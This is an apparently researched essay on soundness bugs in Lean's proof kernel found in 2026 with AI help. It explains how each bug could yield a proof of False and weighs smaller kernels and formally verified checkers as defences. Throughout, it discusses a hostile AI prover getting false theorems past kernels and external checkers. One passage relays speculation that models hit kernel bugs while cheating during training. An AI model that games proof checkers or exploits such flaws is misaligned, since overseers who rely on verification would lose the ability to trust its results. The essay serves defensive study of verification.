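The false disproof of Collatz used one of eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in releases between 22 July and 21 August 2026. People working with AI also found the other seven, along with one more gap that an attacker might have been able to use.

Patrick Hulin found the earliest bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference. Selsam reported the rest in two batches, using the AI specialized in cybersecurity around the end of July and OpenAI's internal models in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the August fixes in the most detail, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days after that release. The notes for version 4.34.0 list the same three August bugs, so anyone adding up the release notes would count them twice.

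| Part of Lean | What it failed to check | Survives export? | External checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque declarations (Hulin) | That the value contains no leftover temporary variables | No | None named |
| Temporary variables elsewhere (possible bug) | The same, in further places | No | Nanoda caught it |
| Module system | Not described in the release notes | No | Nanoda caught it |
| Names in nested inductive types | That users don't choose the kernel's internal names | No | Nanoda caught it |
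| Universe levels | Whether a complicated level can be Prop, the level of statements | Yes | Nanoda caught it |
| Equality cache | That an answer doesn't depend on earlier comparisons | Yes | Nanoda and ind-models rejected it |
| Projections | Whether a type it couldn't classify was a statement | Yes | Nanoda accepted it, lean4lean probably didn't |
| Runtime | That a counter hadn't overflowed | Probably | Nanoda was unaffected |

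The verdicts on export for the first five rows come from The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). De Moura reported that nanoda caught everything in Selsam's first batch. For the bugs that don't survive export, this presumably means only that the exploit no longer worked in the file nanoda read.

### How the bugs worked

While the kernel examines a function, it uses a temporary variable in place of the function's input. A finished declaration must not contain any of these variables, because they have no meaning outside the function. Hulin's bug was that the kernel checked this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose values are hidden from later proofs.

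The bug in nested types was a name clash. The kernel gives its special copies of nested types internal names containing `_nested`, but nothing stopped a user from choosing such a name. Coq's native compiler once had a very similar bug with Greek letters.

The equality cache is harder to explain, because the kernel could give two different results for the same comparison, and neither was dangerous by itself. To save time, the kernel stores a record of which terms it has found equal. Suppose it has found that A equals B and that B equals C. A direct comparison of A with C might still fail, because the kernel's equality test misses some true equalities. Such a failure is normally safe, since at worst the kernel rejects a valid proof. But the cache put A, B and C in one group, so comparing A with C succeeded if the other two comparisons had come first.

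A crafted input could therefore make the kernel reach two different answers to the same question while it was processing one inductive type. The stated type of the recursion rule then did not match what the rule computed, which gave a proof of False. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of which pairs the kernel had compared. They also made the kernel check the recursion rules it generates, which it had previously added without checking.

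The projection bug was a bad default. Before the kernel allows data to be extracted from a value, it must check whether the value's type is a statement. When this check was inconclusive, the kernel treated the type as ordinary data and allowed the extraction instead of rejecting the term.

The last bug in the table was in Lean's runtime, beneath the kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so a proof that created billions of references to one object could push it past its limit. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to prove False. The attack needed a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory. The counter now stops at its limit, an approach the developers took from the programming language Koka.

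### Did they turn up where the record pointed?

Before the summer, Lean 4's past bugs suggested that fast arithmetic and nested inductive types were likely sources of new ones. Nested types produced the bug behind the Collatz disproof and another one. Fast arithmetic produced no published proof of False, but Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2 of GMP, a library for large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain faults that can make Lean unsound in rare cases, and Lean now requires 6.3.0 or later.

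A forecast based on Lean's history alone would have missed most of the seven confirmed bugs. Rocq's longer list has headings that fit four of them. The equality cache bug would come under conversion machines, and the bugs in universe levels, projections and the module system have their own headings, although Lean's module system does a different job from Rocq's. But those four headings contain 34 of Rocq's 49 fixed bugs and cover a large part of what a kernel does, so a forecast that named all four would have been hard to get wrong.

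This count understates the importance of inductive types. The mistake in the equality cache did not involve them, but the exploit used it to produce a faulty recursion rule for one. Thomas, in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, calls inductive types a vulnerable spot that type theorists are still researching. A prover may find a mistake anywhere in the kernel and then exploit it through the most complicated part, so past exploits and past mistakes can involve different parts of the kernel.

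Individual bugs were better guides to other bugs than broad categories were. Hulin's bug concerned leftover temporary variables, and Selsam then found other places that needed the same check. The Collatz bug and the clash of names were both in the support for nested types. The projection bug and the failure to recognize certain universe levels as Prop were both cases where the kernel didn't detect that something was a statement.

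The developers then found that the code for inductive types also needed the repair to the projection check. It contained its own copy of the old, faulty check, even though it should have called the shared one, according to a comment in that file. Coq's developers had likewise missed a variant when they repaired template polymorphism.

Some of this clustering may come from how people searched. Anyone who has just seen a bug in nested types will look there next, and will find bugs there sooner than elsewhere even if other parts of the kernel have just as many. Still, for a developer deciding what to recheck after a bug report, the summer's record supports starting with every other place that relies on the same check.

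### How de Moura's March claims held up

De Moura had written in March that Lean 4's soundness bugs were in extension layers, not in core type checking. The name clash fits this description, and the module system bug probably does too. The equality cache bug is debatable, because the cache exists only for speed but is part of the routine that decides whether two terms are equal.

The bugs in universe levels and projections are much harder to describe as faults in an extension. Both concern whether something is a statement, and a checker for Lean needs to know that to apply the basic rules about proofs. A defender could reply that built-in projections are also a convenience. Nobody can settle that completely without a list of extension layers drawn up in advance, but the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* offers a rough substitute. It treats only the shortcuts for arithmetic and text as optional,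 and none of the summer's kernel bugs was in those, so the claim about location failed as a prediction.

The claim that developers fix each bug within 24 hours is harder to check, because release notes give the date of each version but not the time of each bug report. Developers fixed the Collatz bug well within that time. The standard can also mislead, because a quick fix can be incomplete, as the forgotten copy of the projection check shows.

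De Moura's remaining claim was that at least one independent kernel had caught each bug. Nanoda caught most of the bugs on the list, but it accepted OpenAI's false proof based on the projection bug, apparently because it had the same gap as the official kernel. The release notes name only lean4lean as probably free of that bug, so the claim holds only if lean4lean counts as independent even though it is derived from the official kernel's code.

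For a careful user, the projection proof was in one respect worse than the Collatz case, because it apparently needed only a single mistake that two separately written programs shared. Kumar's Collatz proof had to combine two unrelated bugs and worked only against an old version of nanoda. On 1 August de Moura announced that the online version of Comparator would run nanoda by default. The release notes for 4.33.1, dated 21 August, described a false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda had accepted.

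Nanoda now rejects both of Lean Kernel Arena's tests for this kind of projection, *proj-of-stuck-prop* and *proj-of-subst-prop*, so its author has probably closed the gap. However, the Arena records any failure by nanoda, even a crash, as a rejection.

Lean4lean is written in Lean, so it depends on the same runtime as the official kernel and may have been exposed to the counter overflow, which could not affect nanoda. Neither of these two external checkers was clearly safe from every bug on the list, but for each bug with a reported result from a named external checker, at least one of them was. A prover that had found both the projection bug and the overflow before 21 August might conceivably have attacked all three programs. It would have needed a single file that exploited the projection bug in the official kernel and nanoda and the overflow in lean4lean, and no one is known to have built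 such a file.

### March and August compared

Stérin's agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, had produced no proof of False in Lean's official kernel in March, but the bugs were probably already there. According to the Arena's page on *proj-of-stuck-prop*, official version 4.28.0 already accepted that false proof. Lean publishes a new version about once a month, so 4.28.0 dates from around the time of Stérin's search.

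The rise from zero bugs found in March to seven in the summer doesn't by itself show a large jump in ability, because the numbers are small. Suppose all seven bugs were present in March and Opus 4.6 had an independent 10% chance of finding and exploiting each one. It would then have found none of them 48% of the time (0.9^7). Even with a 35% chance per bug, it would have found none 5% of the time. The March result therefore makes it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could reliably find such bugs, but it doesn't rule out that the same search with more runs would have found a couple.

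There is some evidence that stronger models made a difference. Hulin's find came out three days before Kumar published the Collatz disproof, so Hulin can't have learned where to look from it. His bug was one of the milder ones, because it required code running in the same process as the kernel. In the AI code review experiment described earlier, GPT-6 sol also did far better than GPT-5.6 sol on the same task, so a single model generation can matter a lot.

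The clearest difference is in AI's ability to turn a mistake into a proof of False. In March, Claude had dismissed as harmless some mistakes that experts later exploited. The flaw in the equality cache could easily have been dismissed the same way, since it made the kernel's answers depend on the order of the questions but did no obvious harm. An OpenAI agent nevertheless produced two distinct exploits from it. The one in *proj-of-stuck-prop* required terms whose hashes matched in one context and differed in another. Such terms are hard to construct, which suggests that exploitation had become easier for AI than it was in the spring.

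Guidance had also improved. Stérin had given his agents less precise tips for Lean than for Rocq. Selsam was helping Lean's own developers just after everyone involved had studied a serious kernel bug. The agent that wrote the two cache exploits also started from an issue Selsam had already reported, so its success is weaker evidence that it could find mistakes unaided.

Effort is the least certain of the three explanations. A fair comparison would need the number and cost of all runs in each search, including those that found nothing, but the release notes and postmortem give neither. *Who watches the watchers*, a blog post on verified software, describes the cost of discovering security bugs as collapsing. If so, the summer's searchers may have been able to afford many more attempts than Stérin could. Stronger models probably explain much of the improvement in writing exploits, but it is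 unclear how much they contributed to finding the mistakes.

People directed most of this work. Hulin and Selsam decided to examine Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers judged which of the mistakes mattered. The results show what experts and AI can find together, but a hostile prover working alone would have to choose its own targets and recognize when it had succeeded.

Max, who bet in September that a false proof will soon withstand expert attention, thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or whether models came across some while cheating during training. According to De Moura's postmortem, Selsam's first batch came from work with a cybersecurity AI, so the doubt applies mainly to the August bugs. If a model did come across one of those while it was supposed to be proving theorems, then ordinary training can lead models to kernel bugs without anyone asking for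 them. The lack of human direction would then hinder a hostile prover less than it seems.

### Undercounted, or nearly emptied

Lean's developers fixed eight critical bugs between July and September, whereas Rocq's rate of about four a year would have predicted about one. If bugs had arrived at random at that rate, the chance of eight or more in three months would have been about 1 in 100,000. Rocq's rate reflected how hard people had been looking and was a poor measure of how many bugs the kernel contained.

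This supports the pessimistic reading that the human record badly undercounted the bugs and may still do so. De Moura's first reaction to the Collatz bug also supports this reading. He wrote, "This is going to keep happening," in a comment that appears on Openwall (2026), a site that archives security mailing lists.

The optimistic reading is that a few thousand lines of code held a limited number of bugs, and that AI removed many of them in a few weeks. The order of the finds somewhat supports this. Several of the July bugs were simple omissions, such as a forgotten test for temporary variables or a failure to reserve a name. The August exploits depended on carefully arranged hash collisions or on 18 GB of free memory. If easy bugs were still plentiful, one might expect more of them among the August finds.

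But Selsam may also have been using stronger models in August, and stronger models find harder bugs whether or not the easy ones have run out. The projection bug is also evidence against a steady progression from easy bugs to hard ones. It was a simple bad default in a check that matters constantly, yet both people and AI had missed it until August.

The developers repaired the reported bugs and also changed the kernel to guard against others. A new check on recursion rules is meant to catch any mistake that makes a rule's type inconsistent with its behaviour, and the kernel now checks the types of temporary variables sooner. If these general checks work, they will have removed bugs that nobody had found, and the number of reported bugs will understate how much the kernel has improved.

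The record since the middle of September looks quieter. On 9 September, Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that came from an experiment in which GPT-5.6 reviewed code. The proof didn't use a kernel bug, and it listed an extra axiom that showed that it relied on `native_decide`. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), a mid-October post that looked back on the summer, cited the two August postmortems and no later one.

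An autumn with no new soundness bugs can still be informative. Suppose one forecaster expects the code that existed in September to yield about one more soundness bug a year, and another expects eight. The probability of three months without a new bug would be 78% under the first forecast and 14% under the second, so that result would shift the odds by a factor of nearly six in favour of the first. Three new bugs in three months would shift the odds by a factor of about 90 in favour of the second.

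These numbers hold only if people keep searching equally hard. If Selsam and others stopped looking in September, a lack of bug reports in the autumn would be weak evidence that few bugs remain. New generations of models are therefore a better test than time alone. If the next two generations search the old code thoroughly and find one bug or none, the kernel probably had few left after the summer of 2026, but if each finds another handful, that summer's bugs were an early sample of a much larger number. Bugs that survive export should count the most, because a careful user is safe from the others.

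A period without new bugs could not prove the optimist's case, however long it lasted. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why. A single working exploit proves that a program can be exploited, and anyone can check it by running it. But no finite list of failed attacks proves that a program has no exploit, because that claim covers every possible input. Kang and Kim prove that any search that must stop after a set number of attempts, however clever its guesses, will fail to find an exploit in infinitely many programs that have one.

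Their theorem is about methods that have to work for programs in general, but Lean's kernel is a single program, and somebody may find a proof about it. They also treat assurance as all or nothing, while a thorough search by a strong model makes a remaining bug less likely, even if it can't rule one out.

Lean's kernel is also changing while people search it for bugs. Adjedj, who pointed out the case that the first Collatz repair missed, has begun submitting parts of a planned renovation of the kernel. A bug in his new code would be evidence that rewriting a kernel is risky, but it would say almost nothing about how many old bugs remain after the searches of July and August. Bug counts therefore need to include the date the faulty code was written as well as the date the bug was found.

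## Proposals to make kernels accept less

Many of the kernel bugs from summer 2026 were in features that some proof assistants lack, such as nested types, universe levels and projections. In his post about the false disproof of Collatz, Paulson argues that kernels like Lean's and Rocq's contain too much. A kernel that accepted fewer kinds of declaration would give a hostile prover less to attack, but how much less depends on what its developers could reasonably remove.

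### Deriving features instead of trusting them

Paulson compares proof assistants using Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". Lean's designers postulated inductive types by building a mechanism for them into the kernel, so users have to trust that mechanism. Isabelle and the HOL systems start with a little logic and some rules about functions, and programs outside the kernel derive the rest, including inductive types.

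Suppose a user wants to define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and also contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Isabelle's kernel has no rule for such definitions. A program outside the kernel first writes the two conditions as an operation on sets:

F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S}

Adding members to S never removes any from F(S). A theorem guarantees that every operation with this property has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged. The program defines the even numbers as that set. It then proves that 0 is even, that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and that induction over the even numbers works.

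Lists and trees take more work, but the program handles them similarly. It finds existing objects that behave like the new type and names them. For a recursive function, it needs a measure that shrinks with every call and cannot shrink forever. It then proves that a function satisfying the user's equations exists.

Milner's design, known as LCF after the 1970s proof assistant he created it for, makes this safe. Only the kernel's rules can produce a theorem, so if a bug makes the program that derives inductive types attempt an invalid step, the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. Rocq's guard checker and Isabelle's termination prover do similar jobs, but only a bug in the guard checker can make its system unsound.

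Paulson compares these derivations to breaking rocks. In the 1980s he did one by hand for Martin-Löf type theory, an ancestor of Lean's logic, constructing a large class of recursive functions from its existing rules. Years later he found a paper that cited this work as an extension of the theory, which he had avoided making.

He isn't sure why Lean and Rocq can't do the same, but suspects a technical reason. One likely reason is that their types can contain numbers. A list of length 1 + 1 has the same type as a list of length 2 because the kernel computes 1 + 1. If addition were a derived function whose equations were only theorems, the kernel would treat these as two different types, and users would have to convert between them by hand. Built-in inductive types avoid this problem because they come with computation rules.

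### Four kernels compared

Metamath Zero, which Carneiro designed, is a successor to Metamath, a proof system whose central operation is substitution into earlier theorems. It relies on even less built-in machinery than HOL Light:

| System | What the kernel contains | What users or other programs supply |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath Zero | Substitution, definitions, rules about which variables must differ | The axioms of the logic and everything after them |
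| HOL Light | Ten rules of inference, three axioms, ways to define constants and types | Inductive types, recursion, arithmetic |
| Lean | Universes, computation, inductive types including nested ones, projections | Recursive functions, built from a fixed rule for each type |
| Rocq | Much the same, plus a guard checker, modules and compiled evaluators | Tactics and induction principles |

HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml. Nanoda checks Lean's logic in fewer than 5,000 lines of Rust, and Rocq's kernel has tens of thousands of lines.

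Metamath Zero stores its proofs and still has a tiny checker, which is a counterexample to Paulson's suggestion that only logics with stored proofs seem to need everything in the kernel. The size of Lean's kernel comes from its type theory, so discarding the proof terms would not shrink it much.

Stored proofs also have an advantage against a hostile prover. A HOL Light proof is normally an OCaml program that the recipient runs in the same process as the kernel. Even with correct inference rules, OCaml doesn't fully protect the theorems they produce. It includes an unsafe function that can relabel any value as a theorem, and for many years its strings were mutable, so a program could change the name of a constant inside a finished theorem. De Moura says one of the main advantages of proof terms is that one program can build a proof and another can check it. A cautious HOL Light user could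 record each inference in a file and recheck it elsewhere, but that file would be the kind of stored proof that Paulson considers unnecessary.

Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and says that Isabelle has had more bugs than either, though still few. The simplicity of the HOL Light and HOL4 kernels supports this expert judgement. But Stérin's AI agents searched Rocq's kernel and three Lean checkers, and Selsam searched Lean's kernel, so we can't infer from their results how HOL Light would have fared.

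### Restricting metaprograms

After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, some people suggested removing or limiting metaprograms in Lean. De Moura objected that an attacker has other ways around the elaborator, such as writing compiled files or altering the computer's memory. The restriction would have blocked the route Kumar took but left the bug in place.

Under a stricter version, the recipient would accept only source text, forbid new metaprograms in it, and run the elaborator on a trusted machine. The elaborator would then have rejected Kumar's malformed definition. According to the Lean Language Reference, the three August bugs also needed deliberately constructed input rather than ordinary source code.

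This could be a useful extra check, but the recipient would be relying on a very large program that was never intended as a security barrier. DeepSeek's prover got past the elaborator's error messages by trial and error. Many projects also define their own tactics, which are metaprograms, so the rule would exclude a lot of honest work.

### Refusing what honest users don't send

A kernel can also refuse certain declarations itself, however they arrive. This costs honest users nothing if the elaborator never produces such declarations.

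Lean's developers added a restriction of this kind after the false disproof. The kernel now rejects a definition in which the new type occurs with any parameters other than its own, a rule the elaborator already enforced. But the rule might not have stopped Kumar's proof, because an expression in a phantom parameter can be malformed without breaking the rule.

Refusing all nested types would have stopped the proof, but Lean uses a nested type to represent its own source code, in which one piece of syntax can contain an array of smaller pieces. That type is defined in the Prelude, the first file of Lean's library, which nearly every other file imports. A checker that refused all nested types would therefore refuse a complete export of Mathlib.

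A kernel that rejected nested types could still check any theorem that doesn't depend on them. Tracing every theorem in an export file back to the types it uses would show how much mathematics that leaves. Software verification would probably lose more than mathematics. *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean* (2026) calls nested types fundamental in formalizing computer science, where they can model complex syntax.

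The small checker mini shows the drawback of refusing too much. On the Lean Kernel Arena's tests, it accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs, but it declines 45 of the 150 valid ones and can't check Mathlib. It also declines the test based on the Collatz case, which protects a careful user just as well as rejecting it would.

### Translating nested types

A program outside the kernel can translate nested types into simpler ones instead of refusing them. It first replaces `List Tree` with a special type, `ListTree`, defined together with `Tree`, as Lean 4's kernel already does internally. It can then merge the two types into a single family, with a label that marks each member as a tree or a list of trees. After that, the kernel would not need to support nested types or types defined together.

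Until he read the code in June 2024, even Breitner, who works on Lean, thought the first step already happened outside the kernel.

Two weeks later, in the Lean community forum thread *kernel extension*, Breitner (2024) proposed moving most of the work out of the kernel. The kernel would first accept `Tree` and `ListTree` as ordinary types defined together. Someone would then supply a replacement for `ListTree`, built from the normal list type. The kernel would check that the replacement, its constructors and its recursion rule had the right types, that the recursion rule still computed the same results, and that no definition depended on itself. If every check succeeded, the kernel would substitute the replacement for `ListTree`.

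In the same discussion, Carneiro said he would love to see nested types removed from the kernel. He objected to adding new computation rules afterwards, because rules that might each be correct on their own could together make the kernel compute forever. He wanted a precise description of any change and ideally a proof that it was sound.

Adjedj instead wanted the kernel to accept more kinds of nested type. He argued that this would add little code that users had to trust, because the important checks ran after the translation. This was reasonable, but it didn't cover the Collatz bug, in which the translation hid a malformed expression from those checks.

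A mistake in a translator outside the kernel could not, by itself, have let the prover avoid the type checker. If the translator dropped the malformed expression, it would be absent from the result and could do no harm. If the translator put the expression back, the kernel would check it like any other part of a definition.

Lean 3 provides some evidence for this. Carneiro describes its translator as buggy and incomplete, and Adjedj found that it seemed to run forever on one example. But users didn't have to trust the translator, and nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel.

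In the same discussion, Breitner wrote in October 2024 that if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up, the code for types defined together would be high on his list. The Collatz bug appeared in that part of the kernel 21 months later. Adjedj agreed with him and pointed out that the kernel never checked the recursion rules it generated. Breitner replied that such a check wouldn't hurt and shouldn't take too much computing time.

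Lean's developers added the check in August 2026, after an OpenAI agent used a faulty recursion rule to prove False. The simplest version of Adjedj's idea might not have stopped that attack, because a faulty rule can produce a well-typed result of the wrong type. The new check therefore also requires each rule's result to have the expected type.

### What translation costs

Breitner has since written lean-inductive-models, which translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms so that a checker can validate the result. The Lean Kernel Arena lists a program called ind-models, which appears to be the same one. ind-models rejects all 97 invalid proofs, including the tests based on the Collatz case and the projection bug, and accepts all 150 valid ones.

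The Arena's estimates of processor time give some idea of the cost:

| Library | Official kernel | Extra time for ind-models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 33.7 minutes | 7% |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 9.4 minutes | 12% |
| Proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations | 11.2 minutes | 19% |
| Con-leche, a Lean kernel written in Lean | 3.6 minutes | 41% |
| Cedar, a language for access rules | 2.5 minutes | 60% |

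The two largest increases are for projects that model programming languages or logics, which probably contain many nested types. But the translation may not be the only cause. Ind-models needs 6.0 GB of memory for Mathlib and the official kernel needs 9.9 GB, so the two programs must also differ in other ways. A fair measurement would run the same checker with and without translation. Still, the increase on Mathlib is only 7%, which suggests that Lean 3's translation did not have to be so slow.

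Translation also makes definitions longer. A tree type with one constructor becomes two types with three constructors in total, because the list type adds two. If each node instead holds a list of pairs, each containing a tree and a true-or-false value, the translator must also copy the pair type, which raises the total to four. The recursion rule needs a case for each constructor. This growth depends on how deeply the types are nested, and a type's definition needs translating only once, however many proofs use it.

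Some nested types are hard to translate. The kernel must also check that a new type doesn't appear as an input to a function inside its own constructors, because such types can lead to a contradiction. With nested types, this depends on how the outer type uses its parameter. *Nested Inductive Types* (Lamiaux, Forster and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which nested types can always be translated into types that are defined together. A kernel could accept only nested types that meet such a condition.

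Translation still requires some trusted code. The user's theorem is about the original type, so some program has to confirm that the simpler version matches it. If that program had a bug, a prover could supply a correct proof about the wrong type. Comparing the types is a narrower job than translating them, but an attacker would naturally look for bugs there.

### How many known bugs would a smaller kernel have avoided?

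Lean's developers fixed eight confirmed soundness bugs in July and August 2026. Removing built-in nested types would have prevented two of them, the Collatz bug and the clash with the kernel's internal names. Careful users were already safe from the name clash, because it didn't survive export. Of the five bugs that survived export, or probably did, the removal would have prevented only the Collatz bug.

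Lean's kernel could also have dropped projections, since Lean can express them with its recursion rules. But an attacker might still have been able to exploit the bug, because the developers found a copy of the faulty projection check in the code for inductive types.

A logic like HOL Light's would have avoided far more bugs. It has nothing like Lean's nested types, universe levels, built-in projections or equality cache, so four of the five bugs would have had no counterpart. The fifth was in Lean's runtime, and a HOL kernel also depends on a runtime. Of Rocq's 49 fixed critical bugs, 34 are listed under features that HOL Light's kernel doesn't have.

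These counts overstate the advantage of the smaller kernel, because they include the bugs it would have avoided but not the ones it might have had instead. For example, Isabelle accepted a circular definition in 2015 even though its kernel had no built-in inductive types.

A smaller kernel also doesn't rule out every kind of mistake on Lean's list. Hulin's bug was a missing test for leftover variables in a declaration, and HOL Light needs a similar test. Suppose its kernel let a user define a constant c as x, where x can stand for any truth value. The user could replace x with true to prove that c is true, then with false to prove that c is false. HOL Light prevents this by refusing definitions with free variables, but leaving out that one line of code would make the whole system unsound.

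Removing a few features also helps less against a prover that needs only one flaw. If a kernel has ten parts, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that the prover can find and use, the chance of at least one such flaw is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Removing four parts lowers it only to 47%, and the developers would have to remove nine to get it down to 10%. The parts of a real kernel are not equally risky, so removing the riskiest first would help more. But the summer's bugs that survived export were spread across several parts, including some that Lean needs.

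### Bugs in very simple checkers

A Metamath verifier can be very small; Raph Levien's is about 350 lines of Python. But it still has to handle substitution carefully. For example, Metamath can prove "not every x equals y", provided that x and y are different variables. A verifier that didn't enforce this condition would let a user replace y with x and prove "not every x equals x", which is false.

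Metamath's simplicity also leaves some of the checking to other software. It has no built-in definitions, so users add each one as an axiom. The basic verifiers accept any axiom in the file, and a separate program has to confirm that those meant as definitions are harmless. Someone who ran only the 350-line verifier would miss a contradictory definition. For this reason, Metamath Zero checks definitions in the verifier itself, which makes the trusted program slightly larger but removes the need for a second one.

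Supporting fewer features has not guaranteed soundness in Lean checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a program that declines any declaration that uses a feature it doesn't support, and calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". The program still accepts two of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs. One involves the recursion rule of a nested type, and the other involves an inductive type with an undeclared universe level.

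Six of the Arena's 36 entries decline, crash on or run out of time on at least ten of the invalid proofs. Three of those six accept at least one other invalid proof, compared with six of the remaining 30. So a new checker with few features can be less reliable than an older one with many. This doesn't mean that leaving out features causes bugs, because many incomplete checkers are unfinished.

Lean's developers are now trying to simplify its existing kernel. Adjedj has submitted several parts of a renovation plan, which the developers track as issue 14977, and is also working on even simpler kernels. De Moura says the work aims to make the kernels less complex and to make it easier to validate the specification of what they should accept. The second aim is relevant to the Collatz bug because Lean's developers had no complete written specification to check the code for nested types against.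 To keep the renovation from introducing new bugs, Breitner reviews each change, adds it to a second kernel that has a machine-checked proof of consistency, and repairs the proof.

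## Kernels with their own correctness proofs, October 2026

Breitner keeps the second kernel, con-leche, in step with the official one. De Moura describes it as the first kernel for Lean that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. No matter how many files people test a checker on, a superhuman prover can submit one they never thought of. A proof about the checker covers every possible file, so in principle it makes the record of past bugs irrelevant. In practice, this depends on exactly what has been proved and under what assumptions.

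### From an accepted file to a model

A checker works through an export file and adds each declaration it accepts to an environment, the list of everything that later declarations may use. Con-leche's theorem is that every environment Con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model translates each Lean type into a set and each term into a member of its type's set. Con-leche's proof follows a model that Carneiro designed, in which a true statement becomes a set with one member and a false statement becomes the empty set.

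A proof of False would therefore have to correspond to a member of the empty set. The empty set has no members, so an environment containing such a proof has no model, and con-leche cannot accept that environment.

The natural way to prove such a theorem is one declaration at a time. The empty environment has a model, and the proof must show that whenever con-leche accepts another declaration, the model can be extended to include it. Suppose con-leche had ignored phantom parameters, as the official kernel did before the false disproof of Collatz. Proving this step for nested inductive types would have required a set for the expression in the phantom parameter, but a nonsensical expression has none. Nobody could have finished the proof without adding the missing check. In August de Moura made the same point about lean4lean, which had that bug in a part its proof did not yet cover.

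Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

### The assumption that Gödel's theorem requires

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean needs ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations, such as collecting all the subsets of a set. Lean needs them because each of its universes contains the types below it and allows the same constructions again. Any single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

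Nobody can remove the assumption altogether. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If con-leche accepts everything Lean's logic allows, then an unconditional proof in Lean that con-leche never accepts a proof of False would also prove Lean's own consistency. John Harrison faced the same limit in 2006, when he verified a model of HOL Light's core in HOL Light itself. He could prove that the logic is consistent if its axiom of infinity is removed, or he could add a stronger axiom and prove the whole logic consistent.

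Mathematicians have studied inaccessible cardinals for nearly a century without finding a contradiction. A prover that found one could get a proof of a false statement past every Lean checker, verified or not, because the flaw would be in the mathematics rather than the software.

Consistency alone would also be too weak a guarantee, because a hostile prover may be able to convince people of a false theorem without deriving a contradiction. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of adding to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the enlarged system is consistent too, but its new axiom is false. A perfect checker for that system would then accept proofs of some false statements about numbers, even though it would never accept a proof of False.

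The set-theoretic model deals with much of this problem. Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean's logic and the set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So anyone who accepts the set theory should also accept a valid Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The result doesn't extend to statements about all functions on the real numbers. They formalized in Lean the proof that Lean can prove every such arithmetic statement the set theory can. The converse, which matters more for trusting Lean, has only a proof on paper.

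### The same algorithm in Rust

Con-leche's theorem is about its Lean source code, so it doesn't cover Lean's compiler, its runtime or the library for large numbers. To guard against faults in these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm, meaning that it accepts a file only if the algorithm would. The consistency proof therefore applies to con-ron too.

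In 2024, one of Carneiro's reasons for writing lean4lean in Lean was that Lean, unlike Rust, is designed for proofs as well as programs. Con-ron shows that people can now verify a Rust kernel too, but they have to trust Aeneas to represent the Rust program correctly.

To get a false theorem past both kernels, a prover would need a file on which the compiled Lean program and the compiled Rust program both depart from the algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that Lean's and Rust's compilers or runtimes have the same bug. This is plausible for the runtimes, which have little in common, but the compilers share a component. Lean normally compiles through C with the compiler Clang, and both Clang and the standard Rust compiler use LLVM to optimize code. A bug in LLVM could affect both kernels, though to be exploitable it would have to make two different programs accept the same false theorem.

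Running both kernels is no help if their shared theorem says less than people think it does.

The Lean Kernel Arena also lists con-agua, a checker written in assembly language. It declines the same invalid and valid tests as con-leche and probably uses the same algorithm. Assembly code avoids the optimizing compiler, but the Arena doesn't mention a proof for con-agua.

### Speed and coverage

In October de Moura reported that con-leche needed 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and finished in about 100 seconds using eight threads. Lean Kernel Arena has figures from late November for newer versions:

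| Checker | Correctness proof | Processor time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | None listed | 1.1 minutes | 5.0 GB |
| con-ron | Refines con-leche's algorithm | 9.6 minutes | 4.2 GB |
| nanoda | None listed | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-leche | Consistency | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB |
| Official kernel | None | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Unfinished | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |

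The Arena calculates these times from instruction counts, so they don't include any speedup from running several threads. Con-leche takes half as long as the official kernel, and con-ron takes less than a third as long, which supports de Moura's statement that verification brought no performance penalty. But nano-lean, the fastest unverified entry, is about nine times as fast as con-ron.

Neither verified kernel accepts any of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs. Each declines three of them and six of the 150 valid proofs. Five of those six are tiny test files, but the sixth is Cedar, a language for access rules, so neither kernel can yet check the whole Cedar project.

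These results don't distinguish the verified kernels from the best unverified ones, since 15 other entries reject all 97 invalid proofs. But a correctness proof also covers files nobody has added to the Arena.

### Candle, MetaRocq and lean4lean

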